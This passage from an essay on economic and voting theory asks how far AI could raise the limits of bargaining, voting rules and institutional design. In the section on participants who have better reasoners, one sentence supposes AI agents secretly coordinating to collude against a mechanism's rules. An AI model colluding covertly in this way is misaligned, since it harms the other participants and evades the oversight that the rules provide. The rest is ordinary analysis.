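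The most careful measurement comes from a market of the kind the buyer-and-seller theorem describes, the US wholesale trade in used cars. Dealers bid at auction, and if the highest bid is below the seller's secret minimum, the auction house has the seller and the highest bidder bargain by phone. Larsen (2020), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, used about 265,000 of these negotiations to estimate what the cars were worth to each side, and then calculated the first-best and the second-best. Private information alone would cost only $9 to $59 per car. When the seller was a dealer, the actual bargaining fell short of the second-best by $377 to $1,123 per car. Bargaining lost 12 to 23 percent of the available gains, depending on the type of seller and the assumptions, and in more than half of the failed negotiations, a sale would have benefited both sides.

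*The losses from failed negotiations* (Larsen 2019) puts the potential gain on an average car at $2,400 to $5,000, for cars that typically sell for $6,000 to $10,000. The traders are professionals in an industry with $80 billion in yearly sales, yet they still miss substantial gains. The theorem explains very little of their loss.

Larsen leaves open several explanations for this, and what a better designer could do depends on which is right. The traders may have settled into an inefficient way of playing, as can happen in the midpoint game above, whose equilibria earn anything from nothing to 9/64. Better advice to the traders might then be enough. If alternating offers by phone are inefficient however people play, the market needs new rules. The second-best may also be an unrealistic target, because the mechanism that achieves it is complicated and assumes that everyone knows how the values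 are distributed. A superhuman reasoner could probably estimate the distribution well, but the dealers would still have to understand or trust the mechanism.

### Relaxing the conditions

Each theorem has conditions that sometimes fail, and when they do, better results become possible.

In Arrow's theorem, voters rank options but don't say how good each one is. Suppose the councillors grade each project instead, and the council ranks projects by their middle grade. Ana grades the park excellent, the road good and the school poor. Ben grades the road excellent, the school good and the park poor. Cleo grades the school acceptable, the park poor and the road terrible. The middle grades are good for the road, acceptable for the school and poor for the park. Each councillor still ranks the projects in the same order as before, but the group's ranking no longer cycles. Median grading meets versions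 of all Arrow's conditions rewritten for grades. In a 2012 interview, Arrow acknowledged that his theorem had left out this possibility.

The same grade can mean different things to different people. If Cleo marked more generously and wrote excellent, good and acceptable in the same order, all three projects would tie. When people may have very different standards, grades add no usable information beyond rankings, and a result closely related to Arrow's applies. Numbers have the same problem. The economist Amartya Sen showed that measuring the strength of each person's preferences does not help unless those strengths can be compared between people. Gibbard's theorem also covers grades, so they remain open to strategic voting.

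Some critics would drop the independence condition. In the 2000 US presidential election, it would have required ranking Gore and Bush without regard to what voters thought of Nader, even though he was on the ballot and relevant to the choice. But rules that use this information, such as the Borda count, also let voters manipulate the result by misstating their preferences.

Some patterns of preferences also prevent cycles. Suppose three councillors are deciding how much to spend on a park, and their favourite amounts are £1 million, £2 million and £5 million. If each of them likes an amount less the further it is from their favourite, majority voting always produces a ranking, and the middle favourite, £2 million, wins. The councillor who wants £5 million gains nothing by asking for £50 million, because the middle is still £2 million. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. There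 is some evidence that discussion moves people towards them. But many of the choices that parliaments face, such as between a park, a road and a school, don't lie on a scale from less to more.

Buyers and sellers have more ways around the limit. *Optimal information structures in bilateral trade* (Schottmüller, 2023) lists several from earlier research. With many buyers and many sellers, a simple double auction comes close to full efficiency, because hardly anyone can move the price by misreporting. If what one side knows is correlated with what the other side knows, a designer can use each side's report to check the other's. And if two people jointly own an object, there may be an efficient mechanism for deciding who should have it, although there is none when one of them owns it outright. A stock exchange has at least the first of these advantages, while used-car dealers bargaining in pairs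 have few of them.

### What AI could change

AI might also change the conditions themselves, and so raise the cap.

Verification is the clearest case, because private information limits a mechanism only while it stays private. A finance ministry could use an AI auditor to check a department head's claims against patient records or traffic counts, and would then have to spend less on rewarding honesty. In the team, an AI system that measured each partner's effort would remove the assumption on which Holmstrom's theorem depends. The team could pay each partner for their own work, everyone would work at the full level, and that reason for having outside owners would disappear. But some private information is about what people want, and there is no record to check it against. An inspector can establish that a car needs new brakes, but not that the buyer would have paid £200 more.

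For his theorem, Arrow required a voting rule to handle every combination of rankings because the rule has to be chosen before anyone knows people's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the more one knows about preferences in advance, the fewer combinations a rule has to handle. If an AI system could forecast that a town's preferences on some question would be single-peaked, majority voting would be safe there. Forecasting doesn't help Ana, Ben and Cleo, though, because they disagree even with their rankings fully known. Better information can loosen limits caused by private information, but not those caused by conflicting interests.

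A bolder idea is to replace the ballot, on which people can lie, with an AI system that infers their preferences. Gibbard's theorem still applies, because it covers any actions that determine the outcome. If people know that the system studies their purchases and messages, they have a reason to buy and write strategically. The idea works only to the extent that people can't change the behaviour being studied, or don't think doing so is worth the effort.

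The third change is to make promises easier to enforce. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that the economists d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet had already found efficient mechanisms that need no subsidy. Under these mechanisms, however, some people expect to lose by taking part once they know their own values. If buyer and seller could sign before they knew their values, and could not back out afterwards, the impossibility would no longer apply. Cheap and reliable contracts that did this would be valuable, but they would also hold people to deals they had come to regret. An AI system with no power to command anyone can draft the contract and watch for breaches, but a court still has to enforce it.

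Schottmüller found that giving the traders less information can increase the gains from trade. Suppose the buyer learns only whether the car is worth more than a third of £1,000 to them, and the seller learns only whether it is worth less than two thirds of £1,000 to them. If both answers are yes, they trade at £500. The expected gain is 4/27 of £1,000, which is 89 percent of the first-best, compared with 84 percent for the best mechanism with full information. Some sales go through even though the seller values the car more than the buyer does, but the traders have less private information to lie about. With slightly finer categories, the figure rises to about 97.5 percent. Schottmüller's paper is not about AI, but an AI agent could limit a client's information in this way by examining the car and reporting only the category. A human adviser who had seen the details would find it harder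 to convince anyone that they would stay secret.

### When everyone has a better reasoner

So far we have considered only an AI that works for the designer of the rules. Voters, traders and managers would have it too, and they could use it to exploit those rules.

In the Borda election, one voter could make A win by moving B to the bottom of the ballot. To do this safely, the voter has to know roughly how the others will vote and work out which false ranking would help. Most people don't bother, but an AI assistant could do it for everybody. Suppose the two supporters of B respond by moving A to the bottom of their ballots. B and C then tie for first with 9 points each, while A has 6, even though all three voters honestly rank C third.

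Companies have seen the same thing without AI. Holmstrom (2018) cites the bank Wells Fargo, where strong but badly aligned bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts. A more capable manager would find more ways to exploit such bonuses and hide it better. Auditors would improve as well, and which side gains more probably depends on what is being checked. Even a very good liar would find it hard to invent a customer who has to exist in several independent records, but easy to exaggerate how badly a department needs money.

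More capable participants don't necessarily lower the cap, however. Myerson and Satterthwaite calculated the second-best outcome for a buyer and seller who already exploit the rules as well as anyone could, so making both more intelligent doesn't change the 9/64. Collusion is the exception, because their calculation treats each person as acting alone. AI agents that secretly coordinated could cause losses it doesn't include.

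Real institutions are more exposed because many of them rely on people being more honest or less calculating than the theory assumes. Partners who would be ashamed to slack work harder than 1/10, and a manipulable voting rule works tolerably well when voters simply mark their favourite. If AI advisers removed these habits, the same rules would produce worse results, although the second-best would not change. The exploitation argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI will make governing easier, but a weak defence of present designs, because rules written for human voters and workers would need more redesign than they do now.

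## How far voting rules fall short of the best possible

Nobody can calculate the second-best for a whole parliament, but economists have largely worked it out for a single vote between two options, and majority rule often achieves it. The shortfall is larger when there are three or more candidates, or when some voters have far more at stake than others.

### Two options

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only way of deciding between two options that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets one extra vote break a tie. Treating voters alike means that only the number of votes on each side can count, and treating the options alike means that equal numbers must tie. One more vote for either side must then decide the result.

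May's conditions concern fairness, but a fair rule might still leave people worse off than another rule would. The political scientist Douglas Rae addressed this problem in 1969 by asking which rule people would choose before they knew which side they would be on. Suppose three voters are each equally likely to favour or oppose a reform. Under majority rule, each gets their way 75 percent of the time. If the reform needs unanimous support, the figure falls to 62.5 percent. Rae showed that simple majority rule is best whenever the situation is symmetric in this way, and Michael Taylor and others generalised his result, as *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority* recounts.

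Rae's rules only count votes. Asking people how strongly they feel often fails to improve on this, as Azrieli, Jain and Kim (2025) explain in *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society*. If votes cost nothing, everyone who favours a reform will report whatever strength of feeling most improves its chances, so a rule that keeps voters honest can't let the reported strength change a voter's influence. When all voters' gains and losses follow the same probability distribution, the best rule that treats voters equally is a majority threshold, though not always at half. If opponents typically lose three times as much as supporters gain, a reform should need more than 75 percent of the vote.

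A simple case shows how good this second-best is. Suppose many voters choose between two options, each worth a random amount between 0 and 1 to each voter. A planner who could read minds would pick the option with the higher total. Majority rule achieves about 82 percent of that planner's advantage over a coin toss. (The figure is the average size of a voter's gain or loss, 1/3, divided by the standard deviation of that gain or loss, 1/√6.) No rule that treats voters equally, keeps them honest and doesn't use payments can recover any of the other 18 percent.

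This result depends on each voter's gains and losses being independent of other voters'. According to *The (sub-)optimality of the majority rule*, when they are correlated, another rule can be better for everybody.

### How often majorities cycle

With three or more options, majorities can go round in circles, as they did with Ana, Ben and Cleo, and Arrow's theorem extends the difficulty to every other rule based on rankings. Ranked ballots from real elections allow researchers to check how often this happens. They compare the candidates in pairs and look for a Condorcet winner, someone who would beat each of the others in a two-way vote. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, did this for four large collections:

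| Type of election | Number | Share with a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States, mostly public offices | 538 | 99.6% |
| Scottish local councils | 1,070 | 98.7% |
| Australian states and mayors | 328 | 100% |
| Online polls on a free website | 22,309 | 73.6% |

Only 16 of the 1,936 elections in the first three rows had no Condorcet winner. One was for a school board seat in Oakland, California, in 2022, where Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46.

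The online polls did much worse, but they averaged only 33 ballots for 9 options, and ties are common with so few voters. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) found a Condorcet winner in 86 percent of a more varied collection that included cycling races and rankings of cities. In more than half of the rest, some option lost to none of the others but tied with at least one.

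Cycles are rare when large electorates choose between candidates, but not when legislators divide a fixed sum of money. A majority can always gain by taking money from the other members, so every proposed split would lose a vote to some other split. Parliaments avoid endless votes on the budget partly because governments and committees control which proposals come to the floor.

### Three candidates for mayor

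A country's voting rule may also fail to elect the Condorcet winner. Suppose 40 percent of a town's voters want Adams as mayor, 35 percent want Baker and 25 percent want Clark, and all Baker and Clark supporters rank Adams last. Under plurality voting, each voter names one candidate and whoever has the most votes wins. Adams becomes mayor, although 60 percent of voters prefer Baker to Adams. Britain, India and Canada elect their lower houses this way, as do most US states for Congress.

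Instant runoff voting eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and passes those ballots to the voters' next choice. Clark drops out first, and Baker then beats Adams by 60 to 40. But if Adams's supporters all have Clark as their second choice, Clark is the Condorcet winner, who would have beaten Baker by 65 to 35 and Adams by 60 to 40 in head-to-head contests.

Something similar happened in Alaska's special election for the US House in August 2022. The Republican Nick Begich would have beaten either rival in a two-way vote, but he had the fewest first choices, so he was eliminated and the Democrat Mary Peltola won. In Burlington, Vermont, in 2009, instant runoff also failed to elect the Condorcet winner for mayor, though plurality would have elected a third candidate, whom Todd and Volić rank below both the Condorcet winner and the actual winner.

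Such cases are famous partly because they are unusual. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) quotes a figure of 1.1 percent for how often instant runoff misses the Condorcet winner in US elections. The study itself examined 421 US elections with ranked ballots. In 228 of them, a majority ranked the same candidate first, so plurality, instant runoff and every Condorcet method would have elected that candidate.

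### Simulated elections

Picking the Condorcet winner isn't the same as picking the candidate who makes people best off. Real ballots don't record how much voters gain or lose, so researchers simulate elections in which they know this for every voter. They then score each rule by the welfare of its winners, averaged over thousands of elections:

score = (welfare under the rule − welfare with a random winner) / (welfare with the best winner − welfare with a random winner).

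A rule that always picked the best candidate would score 100 percent, and drawing names from a hat scores zero.

Wolk, Quinn and Ogren (2023), in *STAR Voting, equality of voice, and voter satisfaction*, give voters and candidates positions on a range of political issues, with the voters in clusters, as if in parties or social groups. Voters are better off the closer the winner's positions are to their own. The model includes an opinion poll with some error, after which people vote either honestly or with an eye to who can win. An earlier version of the model gave these scores, where the lower end of each range reflects more tactical voting:

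| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Plurality | about 75% |
| Instant runoff | 79–92% |
| Approval (voters approve as many candidates as they like) | 89–95% |
| Condorcet methods | 86–98% |

The Borda count can even score below zero when everyone votes tactically, which makes it worse than the hat.

In the 2023 version, a Condorcet method and STAR voting scored highest. In STAR voting, voters give each candidate up to five stars, and the two highest scorers enter an automatic runoff. Wolk runs an organisation that campaigns for such reforms, so these results call for some caution. But the low score for plurality doesn't depend on this team's model. Merrill and Tideman (1991), in *The relative efficiency of approval and Condorcet voting procedures*, used ratings of presidential candidates from US surveys between 1972 and 1984. Approval and Condorcet voting chose candidates with very similar average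 welfare, and plurality did significantly worse.

The size of the gap is much less certain, because it depends on the simulated voters and candidates. Accurate Democracy, a website on voting methods, reprints Merrill's simulations of five-candidate elections. When the candidates' views were as spread out as the voters', plurality elected the Condorcet winner in 57 to 81 percent of elections. When the candidates were closer to the centre, they split the votes there, and the figure fell to between 21 and 42 percent. Instant runoff missed the Condorcet winner in 3 to 66 percent of these simulations, compared with the 1.1 percent quoted for real US elections. The simulations probably exaggerate how much the choice of rule matters in practice, since real elections often have only two or three serious candidates.

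The best rule also depends on how much people value their second and third choices. *Optimal Voting* (Armstrong and Mattei, 2026) studies rules that give points for each place on a ballot. To maximise total welfare, the points for each place should match the average value that voters put on the option they rank there. If three options have random values between 0 and 1, these averages are 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the best rule is the Borda count, whose points are also evenly spaced. If voters cared only about their favourite, the best rule would be plurality. If the aim were to protect the worst-off voter, the best of these rules for a large electorate would be close to one in which each voter votes against one candidate.

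These results assume honest voters. Ianovski et al. (2022), in *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules*, simulated small groups voting strategically under 15 rules. They found that the rule that best protects the worst-off when voters are honest is rarely a good choice for that purpose when voters are strategic. A superhuman designer would face the same questions about whose welfare counts and how people will respond, as do researchers who now train neural networks as voting rules. An and Du (2026) review this research in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*.

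Still, plurality looks like a poor rule whenever there are more than two serious candidates. Condorcet described his test in the eighteenth century, yet Britain and Canada use plurality today, which counts against the idea that competition has selected the best designs. But people already know several better rules, which leaves little for a superhuman reasoner to discover.

### Strength of feeling

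Even with two options, majority rule can choose the much worse one. Suppose 51 people gain 1 each from a reform and 49 people lose 10 each. The reform passes because the median voter gains 1, but total welfare falls by 439 (51 − 490 = −439), an average loss of 4.39 per person. Majority rule depends on the median voter's gain or loss rather than the average, so it can lower total welfare when a minority has unusually large stakes.

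Theorists disagree about how common this is. Pivato (2014), in *Condorcet Meets Bentham*, gives plausible conditions under which, in a large population, the Condorcet winner almost certainly maximises total welfare. But Manski (2024), in *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*, finds that without assumptions about how much each person stands to gain or lose, even a planner who knows how well off everyone is now can't tell from a vote which of two policies is better.

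Manski proposes instead that the share of the vote a reform needs should depend on people's average welfare under the present policy. If that average is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the reform should need more than 80 percent of the vote, since most people have little to gain and a lot to lose. If the average is 0.3, 30 percent is enough. This rule minimises the largest loss of welfare that a wrong choice could cause. Manski knew of no voting procedure that works this way. A superhuman designer might produce such an idea, but someone would still have to measure welfare on a common scale, and the parties would have good reason to dispute the measurement.

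Minorities with a lot at stake can also influence the outcome by means other than voting. The legal scholar John Hart Ely, whom Manski quotes, argued that people who care less about an outcome are less likely to vote or to persuade others. If three of the 51 supporters stayed home, the reform would fail.

Rules that respond to strength of feeling can sometimes work without payments, if the designer knows that voters differ. In an example by Azrieli and colleagues, each of two members would either gain 10 or lose 100 from a project, and a third would either gain or lose 1. Each member is equally likely to gain or lose, independently of the others. Among rules that approve the project when enough members vote for it, the best is unanimity, because under majority rule two members could outvote the third and impose a loss of 100. Unanimity has an expected total benefit of about 2.6. Another rule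 also approves the project when only the third member would lose, which raises the expected benefit to 5.

The third member might try to block the project by claiming to lose 100. To prevent this, the rule also approves the project when all three claim to lose 100. Honest members would never produce that combination, but approving it makes the chance of approval one in four whatever the third member says, so that member gains nothing by lying. With larger stakes, such a rule can almost double the benefit of the best threshold. The rule requires accurate odds, which an AI system might estimate well, and members who trust those odds. The advantage disappears if honesty has to be each member's best choice whatever the others do.

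### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting makes people pay for votes, and the price is the square of the number bought:

cost of *v* votes = *v*² × the price of one vote.

If every vote cost the same, anyone who found one vote worth buying would want to buy as many as they could afford. When the total cost is the square of the number of votes bought, each extra vote costs more than the last, so people stop when the next one would cost more than it is worth to them.

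If each unit in the reform example is worth £100, 51 people gain £100 each and 49 lose £1,000 each. Suppose the first vote costs 10p, and everyone thinks each vote has a 1 in 500 chance of changing the result. Each vote is worth 20p to a supporter, who buys only one because a second would cost another 30p. Each vote is worth £2 to an opponent, who buys ten for £10 in total, because the tenth costs £1.90 and an eleventh would cost £2.10. The reform loses by 490 votes to 51.

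In practice, voters would not all have the same chance of changing the result. But *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2014) proves that, under its assumptions, the welfare quadratic voting wastes still becomes negligible as the number of voters grows. In the case where majority rule achieves 82 percent of the first-best, quadratic voting could in theory come close to 100 percent.

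Drexl and Kleiner, in *Why Voting?*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from stricter requirements. They require that honesty be every voter's best choice whatever the others do, and they count money that leaves the group as a loss. Under any rule that treats voters alike and responds to strength of feeling, some voters have to pay. Returning that money would give people a reason to change their votes, so the group has to give it up. For a broad class of preferences, this loss outweighs the benefit of better decisions, and a majority threshold is best. Lalley and Weyl require only that each voter does as well as possible given how they expect the others to behave. Whether majority rule can be improved on therefore depends on how far a designer can rely on those expectations.

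Collusion is a more practical worry. One person who buys ten votes pays 100 times the basic price, but ten people who buy one vote each pay only 10 times that price in total. Anyone with nine friends or false identities can therefore get the same votes at a tenth of the cost. Majority voting is much less vulnerable to this. Drexl and Kleiner cite Bierbrauer and Hellwig, who argue that only voting rules are both robust and proof against coalitions.

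Differences in wealth cause another problem. If £10 matters a tenth as much to a rich voter as to a poor one, the rich voter will buy ten times as many votes on an issue they care about equally. Lalley and Weyl measure welfare in money, so their result doesn't account for this.

Most trials avoid the wealth problem by giving everyone the same number of tokens. In 2019, Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives each received 100 tokens to rank more than a hundred spending bills. The economists Alessandra Casella and Luis Sanchez tested token voting on two samples of Californians, using four proposals for the state's 2016 ballot. Minorities sometimes won, and estimated welfare was higher than under majority rule. But a simpler scheme that let people save votes for the issues they cared about also raised welfare. Because tokens have no use outside the vote, they show which issues matter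 most to each person but not who has most at stake overall. Neither trial gave anyone much reason to organise a vote-buying ring, but a national referendum on taxes would.

### Effects on policy

All these comparisons hold the options fixed. If the same two parties nominate the same two candidates, plurality, instant runoff and Condorcet voting will elect the same person. A better rule changes policy mainly by changing who stands, what they promise, or whose votes count.

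The best-known estimate of such effects is in *The Economic Effects of Constitutions* (2003), by the economists Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini. They compared about 80 democracies in the 1990s and estimated that plurality elections reduce government spending by around 5 percent of GDP relative to proportional representation, in which parties win seats in proportion to their votes. That is a large effect, but countries choose their electoral rules, and a strong labour movement, for instance, might lead to both proportional representation and a large welfare state. Persson and Tabellini used several statistical methods to correct for this, but the economist Daron Acemoglu, reviewing the book, doubted that they had succeeded.

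Evidence from changes within one country is more convincing. Patricia Funk and Christina Gathmann studied Swiss cantons between 1890 and 2000, many of which switched to proportional representation. The switch shifted money from roads to education and welfare, but they found little evidence that it increased total spending. So the voting rule affected policy, though whether voters were better off depends on how much they valued roads compared with education and welfare.

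Italian towns offer a cleaner comparison, because those with more than 15,000 inhabitants hold a runoff for mayor and smaller ones hold a single round. Massimo Bordignon, Tommaso Nannicini and Tabellini compared towns just above and just below the line. Under runoffs, more candidates ran and local tax rates varied less, which fits the theory that runoffs weaken the influence of extreme voters. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026), which uses US survey data, found that Condorcet voting favours moderates more than instant runoff does, but that this advantage shrinks significantly once the model includes more of the factors that affect elections.

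One of the clearest benefits to voters came from a change that left the electoral rule alone. In the 1990s Brazil replaced paper ballots, which many voters with less education filled in wrongly, with electronic machines. The economist Thomas Fujiwara found that far more of these voters' ballots then counted, that state governments spent more on health care, and that fewer babies of less educated mothers were born underweight.

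## Whether competition has already selected the best institutions

Premise 2 of the sceptical case is that the surviving institutions must be close to the best possible because they have come through long competition. This follows only if people have tried enough different rules, and competition has removed the bad ones or pushed the losers to copy the winners. Plurality voting has lasted in Britain even though better rules are well known, so the argument can't hold everywhere, but one exception wouldn't matter much if competition usually works.

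### Survival of the profitable

The economist Alchian (1950) gave this argument its classic form in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only people still moving are on that road, although none of them knew where the petrol was. Companies could similarly end up with good practices without anyone understanding why they work, because companies that make losses disappear. Other companies then copy what the successful ones seem to have in common, and sometimes they find something better by copying badly.

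The law professors Hansmann and Kraakman, in *The End of History for Corporate Law* (2001), applied this kind of reasoning to company law. Before 1800, only a few specially chartered companies combined five features: legal personality, limited liability, ownership shared among investors, managers under a board, and transferable shares. By about 1900, every major commercial country offered a standard company with all five. Countries still disagreed about whom managers should serve. American managers had wide discretion, German employees gained half the seats on the supervisory boards of large companies, and French and Japanese officials steered investment. Hansmann and Kraakman argued that all these models had lost to one in which managers answer to shareholders, while contracts and regulation protect everyone else. They reasoned that companies run this way raise capital more cheaply and abandon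 bad investments sooner, so they should win new industries even where older companies survive.

The spread of the five basic features is good evidence for premise 2. It happened within a century, in countries with very different legal traditions, and no major economy has gone back. The evidence that the shareholder model won is thinner. Hansmann and Kraakman compared America's economic performance in the 1990s with that of Germany, Japan and France, and cited a poll of managers in which four of the five most respected companies were American. They admitted that only fifteen years earlier many people had thought German and Japanese companies were winning because of how they were governed. They answered that American companies were then still run for their managers, so the shareholder model was not yet competing. If so, it had been competing internationally for little more than a decade when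 they declared it the winner. Welsh, Spender and colleagues (2014) object in *The end of the ‘End of History for Corporate Law’?* that the theory doesn't fit how company law has changed since, partly because models that give other groups a say remain important. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Goals of the Corporation and the Limits of the Law* describes the purpose of the public company as an increasingly open question.

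### Competition for votes

The economist Donald Wittman made a similar case for democracy in 1989. He argued that candidates compete for votes much as companies compete for customers. A challenger gains by exposing a wasteful policy, and parties have reputations to protect, so voters can choose fairly well without studying every bill. In his view, anyone who thinks democracies systematically waste resources must assume that voters are very foolish, that competition is weak, or that political bargains are very hard to make. A hostile reviewer in Mises Daily points out that Wittman wrote in 1989 that democratic markets work as well as economic ones, but claimed in his 1995 book only that both work well. The reviewer also complains that Wittman barely describes his standard of comparison.

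In *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence*, Becker (1983) argued that pressure from competing lobbies, rather than from voters, should favour less wasteful policies. Suppose farmers want a subsidy of £100 million. If it costs taxpayers £110 million, they have only slightly more at stake than the farmers. If it costs them £300 million, because the taxes discourage work and the subsidy encourages waste, they have a reason to resist much harder. The farmers also have less to gain from lobbying when so much of the money is lost before it reaches them.

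But this pressure can be weak. If 10,000 farmers share the £100 million, each gains £10,000, while 50 million taxpayers sharing the £300 million loss each lose only £6. In Becker's theory, the outcome also depends on each group's size and how efficiently it produces pressure, so a small, well-organised lobby can still win a wasteful subsidy.

Wittman and Becker were also mainly explaining policies, not the rules for choosing them. Two parties might compete hard under plurality voting to offer a good health service but never compete over the voting rule, because the politicians with the power to change that rule are the ones who won under it.

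### Too few trials

*One analogy can hide another* (2009) recounts that economists often cite Alchian as a defender of the idea that companies maximise profit, while evolutionary economists claim him as one of their own. His argument supports only a weak version of premise 2. Competition can choose only among the things people have tried, and a company survives if it makes some profit, even if it could have made more. Alchian compared this to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if all the runners loaf.

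Companies try many things, but there are fewer than 200 countries, and people who write constitutions borrow heavily from one another. No country has run on liquid democracy or on Hanson's futarchy, so competition can't have rejected either. Countries also tend to keep what they began with. Schneier notes that European countries and the early American states are their current size because that was how much territory governments could manage in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

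Trial and error in small steps can also get stuck at a local maximum. Alchian compared this to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. It crawls to the top of one rock, but would have to climb down again to reach the top of the mound.

Luck can also look like merit. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when its two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if their heirs took over, about a dozen games would still be going after a thousand years. An institution's great age is therefore weak evidence of merit until we know how many others started out with it and what ended them.

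*Well Constituted Constitutions* (University of Illinois College of Liberal Arts and Sciences, 2007) describes a collection of some 760 national constitutions since the American one took effect in 1789. They last 16 years on average, and about 10 in Africa. Publicity for the resulting book, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton's *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, differs on how long half of them survive, with one description giving nineteen years and another nine. On either figure, constitutions end often enough for selection to act on them.

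Constitutions are seldom replaced because they are inefficient. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) found that wars and other crises destabilise them, and it treats ambitious leaders as a principal threat. A president who wants a third term may replace a constitution that allows only two, while a family whose constitution lets it rule for decades has no reason to replace it. The paper also found that some design features make a constitution much more likely to survive, but those features need not make people better off.

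### What competition rewards

Companies survive by making profits, which aren't the same as benefits to society. Hansmann and Kraakman's own example is limited liability when companies injure outsiders. If a factory poisons its neighbours and the damage exceeds everything the company owns, its shareholders lose only what they paid for their shares, and the neighbours bear the rest. Every major country has this rule, though Hansmann and Kraakman think it encourages far too much risk. It survives because future victims don't know who they are, so they can't bargain with the company or organise against it. Competition also holds the rule in place, because if one country made shareholders pay, companies could register somewhere else.

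Even within an industry, efficient companies don't always drive out wasteful ones. Hansmann and Kraakman describe owners who mainly want to run a large business. Such owners will keep expanding as long as they earn any return, so they can undercut an efficient rival whose investors expect a normal return.

Harré (2025) points out in *From Firms to Computation* that competition inside a group may reward selfishness, while competition between groups often rewards cooperation. Suppose two companies have ten departments each. In the first, eight departments share what they know and two hoard it, while in the second, two share and eight hoard. Over some years, the first company's sharing departments double in number and its hoarding departments triple, while the second company's sharing departments stay level and its hoarding departments grow by half. Sharers fall from 80 to 73 percent of the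 first company's departments and from 20 to 14 percent of the second's. Yet they still make up half of all departments, 18 of 36, because the more cooperative company has grown more.

Harré uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, to separate the two effects. If *w* is the growth factor and *π* the proportion of sharers, then

average *w* × change in *π* = effect between companies + effect within companies = 0.12 − 0.12 = 0.

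In politics, the second effect is probably stronger. Politicians compete for office all the time, and those who are good at winning it replace those who aren't. Competition between countries is slower, because few states have disappeared through conquest since 1945 and badly governed ones can last for generations.

### Rules that expectations hold in place

The economic historian Douglass North once believed that institutions tend towards efficiency, but he later changed his mind. In his 1990 book *Institutions, Institutional Change and Economic Performance*, he argued that powerful people usually write rules to suit themselves. Everyone else then learns skills, starts organisations and forms habits that fit those rules, which makes the rules increasingly hard to abandon.

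Bad rules can persist even when nobody benefits from them. Suppose people meet in random pairs, and each gets 1 if both follow the old rule, 2 if both follow a new one, and nothing if they follow different rules. If a share *p* of the population has switched, the new rule is worth 2*p* on average and the old one 1 − *p*. Switching pays only when

2*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/3.

If everyone switched, they would all be twice as well off, but someone who expects fewer than a third of the others to switch is better off staying put. Competition between individuals won't solve this problem, because the first to switch lose, but a government sometimes can. Sweden switched all its traffic from the left side of the road to the right on one morning in September 1967, twelve years after voters had rejected the idea by a large majority.

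Governments can fail at this too. *Bank of Japan's Monetary Policy to Work on Expectations* (2023) examines why Japan's central bank failed, from 2013 to 2022, to bring inflation to 2 percent by changing what people expected. When inflation has been stable for a long time, people know what everybody else expects, and the expectation becomes a convention. The bank then has to change people's beliefs about what others expect as well as their own forecasts. The paper's example of a success is Brazil's Real Plan of 1994, which first had people quote prices in a new accounting unit that held its value and then turned that unit into the currency.

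### Where to expect unused improvements

In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes three properties for judging in advance whether a system still has easy improvements left. A price is efficient if nobody could know enough to show that it is too high or too low. A market is inexploitable if nobody can profit from any errors in its prices. Houses, for example, can stay overpriced because people who think they are overpriced have no way to bet against them. A system is adequate if it leaves no cheap, well-known improvement unused, such as a way to save ten thousand lives for ten dollars each.

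A system should be adequate when some people can see an improvement, have the power to make it, and gain by doing so. Yudkowsky groups the failures under three causes. The people who decide may not gain from the improvement. Those who know something may be unable to convince those who need to know it. And everyone may be stuck in an equilibrium, like the one with the two rules above, that no one can escape by acting alone.

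Companies should have fewer unused improvements than parliaments, because an investor who thinks a company has a bad board can buy shares, replace the board and sell at a profit. Parliaments can't be bought and resold this way, and someone who invents a better voting rule can't charge the millions of people who would benefit. The large measured differences between well-run and badly run companies suggest that the pressure to improve is imperfect even for companies.

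Yudkowsky also warns reformers against overconfidence. *Living in an Inadequate World*, a chapter of the same book, describes people who fail because they assume that doing better on the one thing they care about is enough to win. For instance, a party with an excellent plan for the electoral system still has to beat parties that talk about taxes and hospitals.

Yudkowsky's leading example shows how hard it is to be sure that experts have missed something. He held that the Bank of Japan's tight monetary policy before 2013 had cost the country trillions of dollars, and that an amateur could see this. Matthew Barnett disputes the claim in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*. After the bank began creating much more money, real output grew by only about 1 percent a year between 2013 and 2017. A defender of Yudkowsky could reply that the bank still did too little. The episode can't settle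 who is right, because we can't observe how Japan would have done under a different policy.

### Matching doctors to hospitals

Some markets allow a clearer test, because economists have redesigned them. If competition had already found the best rules, these redesigns should have improved the markets very little.

Unrestrained competition among American hospitals for trainee doctors in the 1940s produced hiring rules that suited hardly anyone. Hospitals made offers earlier and earlier, until students were accepting posts about two years before they graduated, when nobody could yet tell how good the students would be. Medical schools then agreed to withhold students' records until a fixed date, so hospitals began to demand faster answers instead. By 1949 hospitals rejected a twelve-hour deadline as too long.

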